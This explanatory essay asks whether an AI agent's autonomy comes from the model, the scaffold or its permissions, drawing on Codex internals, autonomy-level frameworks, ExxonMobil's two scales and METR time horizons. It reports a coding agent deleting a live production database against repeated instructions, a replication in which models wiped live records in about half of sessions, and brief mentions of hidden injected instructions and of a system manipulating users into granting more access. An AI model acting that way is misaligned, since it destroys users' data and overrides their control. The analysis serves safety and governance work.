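# Is an AI agent's autonomy a property of the model, the scaffold or the permissions it is given?

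## What are the model, the scaffold and the permissions of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to pursue a goal. A chatbot can suggest a command for the user to run, but an agent runs the command itself, reads the result and decides what to do next. Programming is the main use so far. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering makes up nearly half of the Claude models' tool calls through the company's public interface. Other agents answer customers, trade cryptocurrency or sort email.

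An agent's autonomy is, loosely, how much it does before anyone checks it. The usual candidates for what determines this are the model, the software that runs it (the scaffold) and the access it has been granted (the permissions). The word "agent" is itself unsettled. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found it applied both to systems that only call a tool and to systems that pursue an objective over many steps. A workable definition comes from NIST, the US standards agency, whose *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools".

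### One task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses a small job to explain how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Codex runs in a terminal on the user's own computer, and the user asks it to add an architecture diagram to the project's README file.

Before the model receives the request, the software around it assembles a prompt. The prompt holds standing instructions, a list of tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search and any others the user has added), a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask first, and the name of the current folder. The user's request comes last. The model then produces text containing some reasoning and a request to run `cat README.md`, the command that prints the file. The file is opened only when the software runs the command. The software then appends the output to the prompt and queries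 the model again with the longer version. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

The model is the trained network that chooses each next step, including which tool to use, the exact command, and whether to stop and ask. On its own it has no loop and no memory between calls (Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, 2026). In a single step described in lecture slides from UT Austin, the model chooses to run the tests, the software around it checks the policy and routes the call, and the operating system runs the test program with ordinary permissions.

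A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, as measured by tests. This is easy to confuse with its propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the choice. For example, any competent coding model can publish a half-finished change to a public repository, but whether it does so unasked depends on its propensity, which a capability score does not measure.

The scaffold is the software around the model: prompts, the loop, memory, tool descriptions, subagents and stopping rules. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agent systems, nearly all of them for coding, and found the same seven parts in each, though some were minimal. The smallest system has about 100 lines of code and one tool, the shell. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) compared thirteen open-source scaffolds and found that the number of tools the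 model could call ranged from 0 to 37. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness". Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, while Barbaste and colleagues treat the words as near-synonyms. Questions about autonomy don't require this distinction, so "scaffold" here covers both.

A scaffold can change an agent's behaviour in ways the user doesn't see. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long job the scaffold replaces the history with a summary, in a process called context compaction. Seven of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied do this automatically once the history passes a threshold. The summary can omit things, including what the user originally wanted, so Mistral's coding agent adds the user's earlier messages back alongside it. Scaffolds also start subagents, which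 are additional agents that do part of the job. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent running in the background cannot ask the user a question, so the scaffold blocks any action that would require one.

Permissions are what somebody has authorised the agent to do, through credentials, network access, tool lists and approval settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes two main controls in Codex: the sandbox mode, which sets what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy, which sets when it must ask before acting. Under the preset that OpenAI recommends for version-controlled folders, Codex can read, edit and run commands inside the folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit elsewhere or use the network. It could therefore make the README edit without asking, but would need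 the user's approval to download a drawing program first.

Codex's sandbox and approval settings are independent. A user can make Codex read-only and also tell it never to ask for approval, so it runs without prompts but can't change anything. A single flag removes both the sandbox and the approvals, and Codex then also runs without prompts. The number of prompts is therefore a poor guide to an agent's freedom unless one also knows what the sandbox allows.

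An agent's reach is what it can actually do, including through access nobody meant to give it, and reach can exceed permissions. Codex sandboxes its own shell tool. Users can also connect tools from outside programs through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but Bolin notes that Codex does not sandbox these tools, so they have to enforce their own limits. If a user turns off network access for the shell, the agent may still be able to use the internet through a connected tool. OpenAI requires approval for destructive calls to such tools, provided the tool labels itself as destructive.

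### Where the approval prompt belongs

An approval prompt is software that ships as part of the scaffold. Barbaste and colleagues count safety and permissions as one of their seven parts. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code lists "permission gating" among the things the harness supplies, and United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) extends the term "harness" to cover the operational configuration around the model as well as the code. If this classification is right, permissions are part of the scaffold, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two determines autonomy.

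Sorting by function works better. The approval prompt counts as a permission because it limits what the agent may do without a person. The sandbox, a list of allowed websites and a cap on spending are permissions for the same reason. Whoever runs the agent can change any of these without changing the loop, the memory or the instructions, so permissions and scaffold can be tested separately.

Tool lists are also part of an agent's permissions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) argues that leaving a tool off the list is safer than blocking it at run time, because a model that sees a dangerous tool can argue for using it and probe the check for gaps, while a model without the tool cannot attempt the call. This argument is weaker when the list includes a general-purpose shell, which can do the work of many tools. The wording of a tool's description belongs to the scaffold,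 because it influences what the model chooses but does not change what the agent is allowed to do.

Plain-language instructions are the hardest to classify. The Codex prompt contains a passage about file permissions and network access, but the operating system enforces those limits. A user's instruction to "make no changes today" restrains the agent only as far as the model follows it. Neither text is a permission in the sense used here, because both rely on the model's propensity to follow them, which is a weaker kind of limit.

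A drawback of this convention is that it counts effects as due to permissions when a study of whole harnesses would attribute them to the scaffold. Two authors can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether permissions or the scaffold matters more.

### The environment, a fourth factor

The model, scaffold and permissions do not cover the agent's environment, which is the systems, data and task it works with. The environment includes hazards that nobody put there on purpose. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of public reports, similarly treats agent failures as system failures, because the model's behaviour causes harm in combination with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority.

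In the best-known case, in July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a software development company, deleted a customer's live production database. The user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. In their version, a user reports a broken search in a demo application during a freeze on changes. The project's tests share a database with the live site, and the test setup recreates one of the database's tables. An agent that repairs the search and then runs the tests, as a conscientious programmer would, deletes 1,206 live records.

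Wang and colleagues call the shared database the hazard, meaning the part of the environment blamed in the report. They also built a matched control, which is identical except that it removes the suspected cause by having the tests write to a temporary database. They then compared harm rates, the share of test sessions that end in harm. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. The models, the loop and the task were the same in both conditions.

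The figure of about half does not hold for every product. When Wang and colleagues ran the same test on Codex and Claude Code, three sessions each, both asked for permission because of the freeze and neither lost a record. Three sessions each is a small sample, but the results suggest that the outcome depends on more than the hazard.

The experiment also comes close to separating capability from propensity. For each rebuilt incident, Wang and colleagues had both a scripted program and a model instructed to act recklessly try to cause the harm. If the reckless runs succeed, the harm is possible in that environment. The ordinary runs then show how often a model causes it without those instructions. The reckless runs only approximate a measure of capability, because they test whether the environment allows the harm more than how skilled the model is.

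There is no sharp line between environment and reach. Because the database was shared, permission to run the tests also let the agent erase live data. This can be described as a hazard in the environment or as an agent with too much reach, and the fix is the same either way.

### Three deployments of one agent

A consequential action changes something outside the agent's own scratch space, such as by deleting, sending, paying or publishing. NIST uses nearly the same criterion, "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". For example, editing the README is a consequential action, but printing it is not.

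A human checkpoint is a point where a person sees what the agent has done or proposes to do and can stop it. An approval prompt is a checkpoint if someone reads it. Looking at the running session is another, since the user of a coding agent can usually interrupt it. Codex can send approval requests to a second AI agent instead of the user, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The swap does leave the permissions unchanged, but it removes a human checkpoint because no person sees the request any more.

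Actions per checkpoint is the number of consequential actions divided by the number of human checkpoints over the same task or period. Reversibility is whether anyone can restore the state that existed before an action, who can do it, how fast, and with how much money or effort. Effective autonomy is how much an agent can change in a given deployment before a person can stop or correct it. That definition is contested, since some frameworks treat autonomy as a property of the model or the design, though Anthropic also calls it "not a fixed property of a model or system".

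In an invented example, three organisations deploy the same model in the same scaffold, but in different ways, to carry out a task that takes 40 consequential actions.

| Deployment | Where the agent works | Human checkpoints | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A test copy with snapshots | 40: a person approves each action | 0 of 40 |
| B | The same test copy with snapshots | 2: reviews of the plan and of the result | 0 of 40 |
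| C | Live systems, with live credentials | 2: reviews of the plan and of the result | 4 of 40 |

A, B and C all use the same model, so the model's capability can't show which is the most autonomous or the most dangerous. A takes 1 action per checkpoint, while B and C each take 20. Reversibility instead groups A with B and separates C. The way to choose among these measures is to see which one tracks harm.

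"Tracks harm" can mean that a measure predicts how often harm occurs or how bad it is, and a measure may do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each action independently has a 1% chance of being a mistake and that the reviews catch none of them. The chance of at least one mistake in 40 actions is then 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, in both B and C. In B, someone can undo the damage by restoring a snapshot. In C, four of the actions are irreversible, and the chance that at least one of them goes wrong and causes a lasting loss is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. Mistakes are therefore equally frequent in B and C, but the worst outcomes are more severe in C. In A, a person who reads each request may catch some mistakes beforehand, though they may be reading less closely by the fortieth request of the day.

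Any comparison of harm rates also depends on how the researcher defines "harm". If a deletion that someone reverses within a minute counts, B and C have the same harm rate. If only lasting loss counts, B's rate is zero, and reversibility appears to predict how often harm occurs.

Deployment C seems harsher than ordinary use. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, compared with 10% of the consequential actions in C. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because many tool calls only read data. Anthropic adds that a single error among the rare risky actions can still have significant consequences. For such errors, Wang and colleagues recommend least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. If the production credentials are in an account the agent cannot use, a wrong command may still run, but it does less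 damage.

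## Where do the main frameworks locate autonomy?

Engineers were arguing about where a machine's autonomy lies long before language models existed. Part of the disagreement is over whether "autonomy" means the ability to manage without help or freedom from supervision. A test of the machine can measure the first, but the second also depends on who is watching and what they can stop.

### Scales for submarines, cars and robots

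The usual starting point is the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely operated underwater vehicles. The scale runs from a person doing the whole job to a computer that decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The middle levels concern approval. At level 5, the computer acts only if the person agrees. At level 6, it announces the action early enough for the person to stop it, and goes ahead if they don't.

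Each level describes how a person and a computer divide the work, so the same machine can move up and down the scale. A manipulator arm that MIT researchers were building at the time could run a stored program to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box. The operator could take control at any point by pulling on the control stick, without any change to the arm or its computer. The level depends on the procedure the person and computer are following at that moment.

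The best-known scale is the one for cars. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016, defines six levels from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). The levels apply to a feature, such as adaptive cruise control, and only while it is on, although people often speak of a "Level 2 car". A feature also has an operational design domain, which according to Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes when and where it is meant to work. One car can therefore operate at several levels during a single trip.

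J3016 assigns levels by the role the design gives each party, whether or not they perform it. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver. This makes the classification easy to apply from design documents, without observing any driving, but much less useful for predicting accidents. By the same rule, an approval prompt on a coding agent would count as supervision even if the user clicks "yes" without reading.

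NIST's scheme for unmanned vehicles, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang and Messina, 2007), sets out metrics along three axes instead of a single scale: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the vehicle's independence from people. It uses the term "contextual autonomous capability", where "contextual" means that a score applies to a vehicle on a particular mission in a particular place. The evidence for a score is a trial under stated conditions. A robot that crosses a car park unaided may need constant help in rubble.

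In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues wanted to drop levels of autonomy altogether. They were responding to a 2012 report in which the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board recommended that the department abandon its debate over how to define them. They divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed because failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its competence justifies.

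With two quantities, machines are hard to rank on a single ladder, because one machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness. The Defense Science Board made the related complaint that a mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and each can have its own division of labour between person and computer. Similarly, a coding agent may edit files freely, ask before using the network and have no means of deploying anything, and no single number describes all three arrangements.

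Bradshaw and colleagues also reject the idea that autonomy is a "widget", a component that a designer can add to a machine. They describe it as an idealised characterisation of the interactions between the machine, the work and the situation. A thermostat works well alone only because its task is so narrow. On this view, assessing autonomy requires watching the machine at work with the people around it. The argument is convincing against assigning a single level to a whole system, but less so against assigning a level to one function in one setting, which is roughly how SAE uses levels.

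### From the agent's capacity to the user's role

Researchers often treat an AI agent's autonomy as a capacity. In their survey, Lassiter and Bent describe it as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and they quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Under such a definition, evidence of autonomy comes from benchmarks that measure how far an agent gets without help.

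*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also defines autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction or control. But its six levels, adapted from the driving scale, describe the agent's relationship to its principal, meaning whoever it acts for. At A.1 the agent can do a single automated task, and everything else happens under the principal's direct oversight. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight. Someone assigning these levels has to know how people supervise the agent as well as how capable it is.

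Autonomy is one of their four dimensions, alongside goal complexity, generality and efficacy, which is the agent's power to affect its environment. They score efficacy by combining how much the agent can change with whether it works in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly on the physical world. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score A.3 for autonomy. AlphaGo gets only E.1 for efficacy, because its moves affect nothing beyond a game of Go, while Claude gets E.3. A Waymo self-driving car scores A.4 and E.4.

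Separating autonomy from efficacy is useful for predicting harm. Efficacy depends partly on whether anyone can reset the environment, so two equally autonomous agents can differ greatly in the damage they can do. The categories fit today's software agents poorly, though. An agent that deletes a live database needs no human intermediary and touches no physical object, so it is unclear which column it belongs in. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grid as a heuristic that needs refinement.

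They say the model alone does not determine an agent's profile. One foundation model's profile "may vary hugely" with the environment and with the tools and scaffold that developers add. An assessment therefore applies only to the deployment it covered, and assessors have to redo it when the tools change.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, defining it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The paper separates this from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody checking it. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

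Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role. To show that the levels do not depend on capability, they vary only that role. Every example uses the same model, which can operate a computer, with the same tools, desktop environment and request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- With the user as operator, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when the user clicks a button and completes lines of code.
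- With the user as collaborator, the agent drafts a plan that the user edits, and they divide the work. The agent reads reports while the user analyses datasets, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- With the user as consultant, the agent plans and carries out the work over longer stretches. It asks which literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take direct control.
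- With the user as approver, the agent involves the user only when the consequences are high.
- With the user as observer, the agent works alone, and the user's remaining power is something like an emergency shutdown.

Calling autonomy a design decision explains who sets it, but not which component it belongs to. A developer who wants the agent to consult its user could train the model to ask, tell it to ask in the prompt, or write software that halts the loop until the user answers. All three would nominally give the user the same role, but only the halt still works when the model would otherwise continue without asking.

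Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI system, so an agent at the approver level may have no human reviewing its actions. Anyone using the levels to predict harm would have to record separately whether the approver is a person.

Feng and colleagues want evidence from evaluations in which a user works with the agent, since ordinary benchmarks measure only what it completes alone. They also propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" so that other developers know how an agent behaves.

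### ExxonMobil's two scales

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil proposes to make decisions about agents using two scales, one for what a system can do and another for what the company lets it do.

| Level | Capability (C1 to C5) | Allowed autonomy (A1 to A5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns a result when called | Runs one bounded task each time a person calls it |
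| 2 | Reasons well enough to help a person decide | Gives advice; people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans, calls tools and completes a task that a person has defined | Carries out a workflow under supervision, with approval, reversible steps or other mitigation |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed constraints; nobody approves single actions |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes | Acts within set policies without routine human intervention |

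Reviewers first assess what the system can technically do, which limits the allowed levels they may consider. They then look at the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions, who is accountable and what mitigation exists. The decision depends mainly on whether the risk is acceptable, which ExxonMobil judges with the risk questionnaire it already uses for other AI projects. If the risk is too high, the reviewers consider a lower level. The process ends at A1, and a system whose risk is still unacceptable there goes back for redesign.

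Zheng and colleagues apply this to two systems already in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. A supervisor agent takes a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and passes it to three sub-agents in turn. The first locates the gaps, the second reads the logs for the cause, and the third starts a repair job. They rate the system C4 but run it at A3, so a person approves the consequential steps, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems rely on.

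The other system answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, where staff have about 20,000 unstructured field reports to review each year. It rates C3 and runs at A2, so it only advises. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record or undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. In both cases, reversibility helped determine how much freedom the system got.

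Each sub-agent in the data system is at C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system at C4 because the supervisor breaks a goal into parts and combines the results. They recommend always rating the composed system. Capability in their sense therefore already includes much of the scaffold, so a C-level does not describe the model alone.

The allowed levels have an ordering problem of the kind Bradshaw and colleagues described. An A1 agent executes a bounded task when someone calls it, while an A2 agent only recommends, so an A1 agent could change more despite its lower level. Agents at higher levels reason more independently, but they would not necessarily take more consequential actions.

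### Leaving the model out, and putting the user in

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, study loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer effectively direct an AI system or intervene in what it does. They assess three "extrinsic" factors, which concern what surrounds the model. They set aside capabilities and propensities, which they call "intrinsic" factors, because researchers do not yet understand well enough how these contribute to loss of control.

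The first is the deployment context, which combines the use case with the environment. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, and permissions are its authorisations to use its capabilities through those affordances. For example, an email account is an affordance, and being allowed to send messages without approval is a permission. Reviewers ask whether the context is high-stakes, whether the task needs each affordance, what else each affordance would make possible, and how far they can reduce the permissions.

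All of this is possible before anything goes wrong and without testing the model, which is a considerable practical advantage. But Stix and colleagues chose these factors because people can act on them today, and they do not argue that the model is unimportant. In their account of how control might eventually fail, a system needs sufficient capabilities as well as access and permissions, and there must be a trigger such as misaligned behaviour or a malfunction.

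Anthropic's study of how people use Claude concludes that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model affects autonomy by stopping to ask, the user by choosing how closely to supervise, and the product through its defaults and controls. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives a slightly different list, holding that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, harness, tools and environment.

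The list of model, scaffold and permissions leaves out the user. If two people run the same agent with the same settings, and one watches the screen while the other is away, only the one watching can stop it. Anthropic argues that evidence about autonomy has to come from deployments, because no test before release can show how people will supervise an agent.

### The EU and Singapore

Regulators use the concept of autonomy without choosing among these positions. The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy" and requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. This treats autonomy as a feature of a system in use. The Act also attributes autonomy to models, since its criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can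 access. Stix and colleagues note that the accompanying code of practice includes loss of control among the systemic risks.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is closer to ExxonMobil's approach. It asks organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data in advance, and to decide which checkpoints require a person's approval.

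### Changing one component at a time

One way to compare the positions is to change either the model, the scaffold or the permissions, while keeping the other two, the environment and the user's attentiveness the same, and see whether autonomy changes. The result depends on how autonomy is defined. This comparison uses effective autonomy, which is how much the agent can change things before a person can stop or correct it.

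Permissions are the easiest to vary. Zheng and colleagues write that their data-repair system could run at A2 instead of A3. It would then find the gaps and recommend repairs for people to carry out. The model, the sub-agents and the C4 rating would stay the same, but the system would no longer make any repairs itself. Capability therefore does not determine effective autonomy. Somebody who defines autonomy as capacity can reply that the system is just as autonomous at A2 but has less chance to show it. That use of the word is consistent, but a measure that stays the same when the system stops making repairs won't predict harm very well.

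A stopping rule is one way the scaffold affects autonomy. ExxonMobil's engineers limit how many times each sub-agent can repeat its loop, and a typical chain of reasoning is three or four steps. If a developer raised such a limit from 4 steps to 400 without changing the model or credentials, the agent could take up to a hundred times as many steps before it had to hand control back. It might not use the extra steps, since many tasks finish early, but effective autonomy concerns what the agent can do.

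Changing the model also makes a difference, and here the argument is harder to settle.

### The case for the model

With every approval prompt switched off, an agent pauses before a consequential action only if the model chooses to or the person watching interrupts. Anthropic gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent does not know what the cap is. One model might stop and ask whether it should look up the company's policy, while another with the same tools and settings might guess and resubmit. Over a long job, such differences determine how often a person hears from the agent.

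Developers can train models to pause rather than make assumptions. Anthropic does this by putting Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforcing the choice to pause. It reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often on complex ones.

A model can also detect dangers that a fixed rule would miss. A rule that requires approval for deletions will flag harmless temporary files, and it may allow a test suite that happens to wipe a live database, as in the reconstruction of the Replit incident. Codex and Claude Code both requested approval first in that reconstruction, but they are complete products, so the result can't be attributed to their models alone.

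One reply is that asking a question requires a way to send it and someone to answer it. Claude Code's background subagents can't ask, however inclined their model is to do so, and the scaffold blocks some actions for that reason. If it allowed those actions, the same model would be more autonomous with no change in its tendencies. An agent that runs overnight with nobody on call has a similar problem, since it can ask but no one will reply before morning.

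Anthropic's usage data are also decent evidence that capability isn't the only cause of longer runs. The longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code lengthened smoothly across several model releases. If capability alone drove their length, it should have jumped at each launch. The data are weak evidence about propensity, and they can't show how much each cause contributed, because the users, their tasks and the product were all changing over the same months. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop itself at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the user approves a whole plan before work begins, may influence when it stops.

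For anyone responsible for an agent, the most important reply is that permissions are more reliable than a model's tendency to ask before acting. If a credential doesn't allow deleting records, no model can use it to delete them. A tendency to ask disappears if someone installs a model without it, and it can fail if the model follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. Anthropic, which has reason to stress its training, accepts that a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can still undermine a well-trained model.

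The model still matters, but how much depends partly on the agent's permissions. If the agent has read-only access, swapping one model for another changes nothing outside the agent. If it has live credentials and no approval prompts, the swap may determine whether a database gets deleted. Permissions and any unintended access determine what the agent can change, while the scaffold and the model's tendencies determine how much of that it does change. Because the importance of each component depends on the other two, a general ranking of the three would be misleading.

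Anthropic notes that stopping to ask is "itself a form of agency", because the model could have continued. Choosing when to consult people is an exercise of autonomy if the word means making one's own decisions, but the pause reduces autonomy if it means acting without people. Effective autonomy is autonomy in the second sense, since a person can step in during the pause.

In practice the components also influence one another. People give more freedom to an agent they have come to trust, so a better model can lead them to grant broader permissions. Stix and colleagues worry that a highly advanced system could also manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more access. A substitution test that holds permissions fixed would miss both effects.

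### Capability as a ceiling

ExxonMobil's framework rates capability and permission separately, but capability limits permission. Its capability table sets the highest level of permission a system can have: A1 for a C1 system, A2 for a C2 system, and so on up to A5 for C5. Reviewers may set a lower level, as they did for both of the systems described, but not a higher one.

The ceiling is a rule for reviewers, and the technology doesn't enforce it. A company could connect a weak model to live systems, switch off the prompts and leave it running. Its effective autonomy would be high, and Bradshaw and colleagues would call the arrangement over-trust. A capability rating can show that such a deployment is unwise, but it is not an upper limit on the autonomy agents have in use.

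The rule also seems too strict for simple machines. A thermostat would presumably rate C1, which limits it to A1, where a person starts every task. Yet thermostats run unattended for years, and so could the calculator agent that Feng and colleagues describe. Zheng and colleagues allow in their text that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but their table does not include this case.

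For more complex agents, the ceiling rests on the assumption that more capable systems can safely have more freedom. That would be true if they made fewer harmful mistakes than weaker systems with the same permissions. Zheng and colleagues give two worked examples but no data on whether they do. A more capable system might also find more ways to use its access, including unintended ones, in which case the rating that raises its ceiling would be a reason to lower it.

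## What does a model's capability say about its autonomy in use?

ExxonMobil's reviewers rate a system's capability by judgement. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If autonomy were a property of the model, this would be a natural way to measure it. Such tests also influence how developers assess risk, because developers can run them before customers use the model.

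### How METR fits a time horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. Where it has no reliable human times, it mostly uses expert estimates. The suite has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

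The model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores. The model needs a scaffold to attempt the tasks, and METR chooses one after trying the model on a small practice set. A time horizon therefore describes a model inside a scaffold that METR picked to bring out its abilities.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the length of the task. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

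P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, whatever the value of k.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two points give a k of about 0.8. The curve predicts success on about 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks, and it reaches 99% only for tasks of about half a minute. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Still, a two-hour horizon doesn't justify leaving an agent alone with live credentials for two hours.

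On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every task of that length.

### Models that outgrow the test

The blog emptysqua.re, reviewing METR's original 2025 study, gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the horizon doubling roughly every seven months. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early 2026 the horizon had reached about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later.

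The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. It was so wide because the task suite, even after METR (2026) enlarged it in January, had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The figure for Opus 4.6 is thus one of the last below that limit, and several stronger models have come out since.

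METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, though they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

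The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. A model with twice the horizon also isn't twice as capable in any general sense. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

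### From test results to thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions. The developer describes in advance an ability that would make serious harm more likely, tests new models for it, and commits to stronger safeguards or a fuller risk assessment once a model has it. The current version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in July 2026.

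*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's threshold for AI speeding up AI research. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

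This threshold is based on the effect of models in use rather than on a test score. One likely reason is that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, so they no longer separate one strong model from another. The effect of models in use depends partly on how much work Anthropic's staff hand over to agents. A company that owned the same model but never let it run an experiment would see no acceleration. Even the capability thresholds, then, have begun to depend partly on how models are deployed.

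It is unclear whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold. The company wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the previous edition, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

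When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer's obligations change. The customer still decides what any particular agent may do, for example by choosing the credentials and approval settings when connecting the model to a database.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, comes closer to measuring capability in use. It estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help, and groups the tasks by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

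| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

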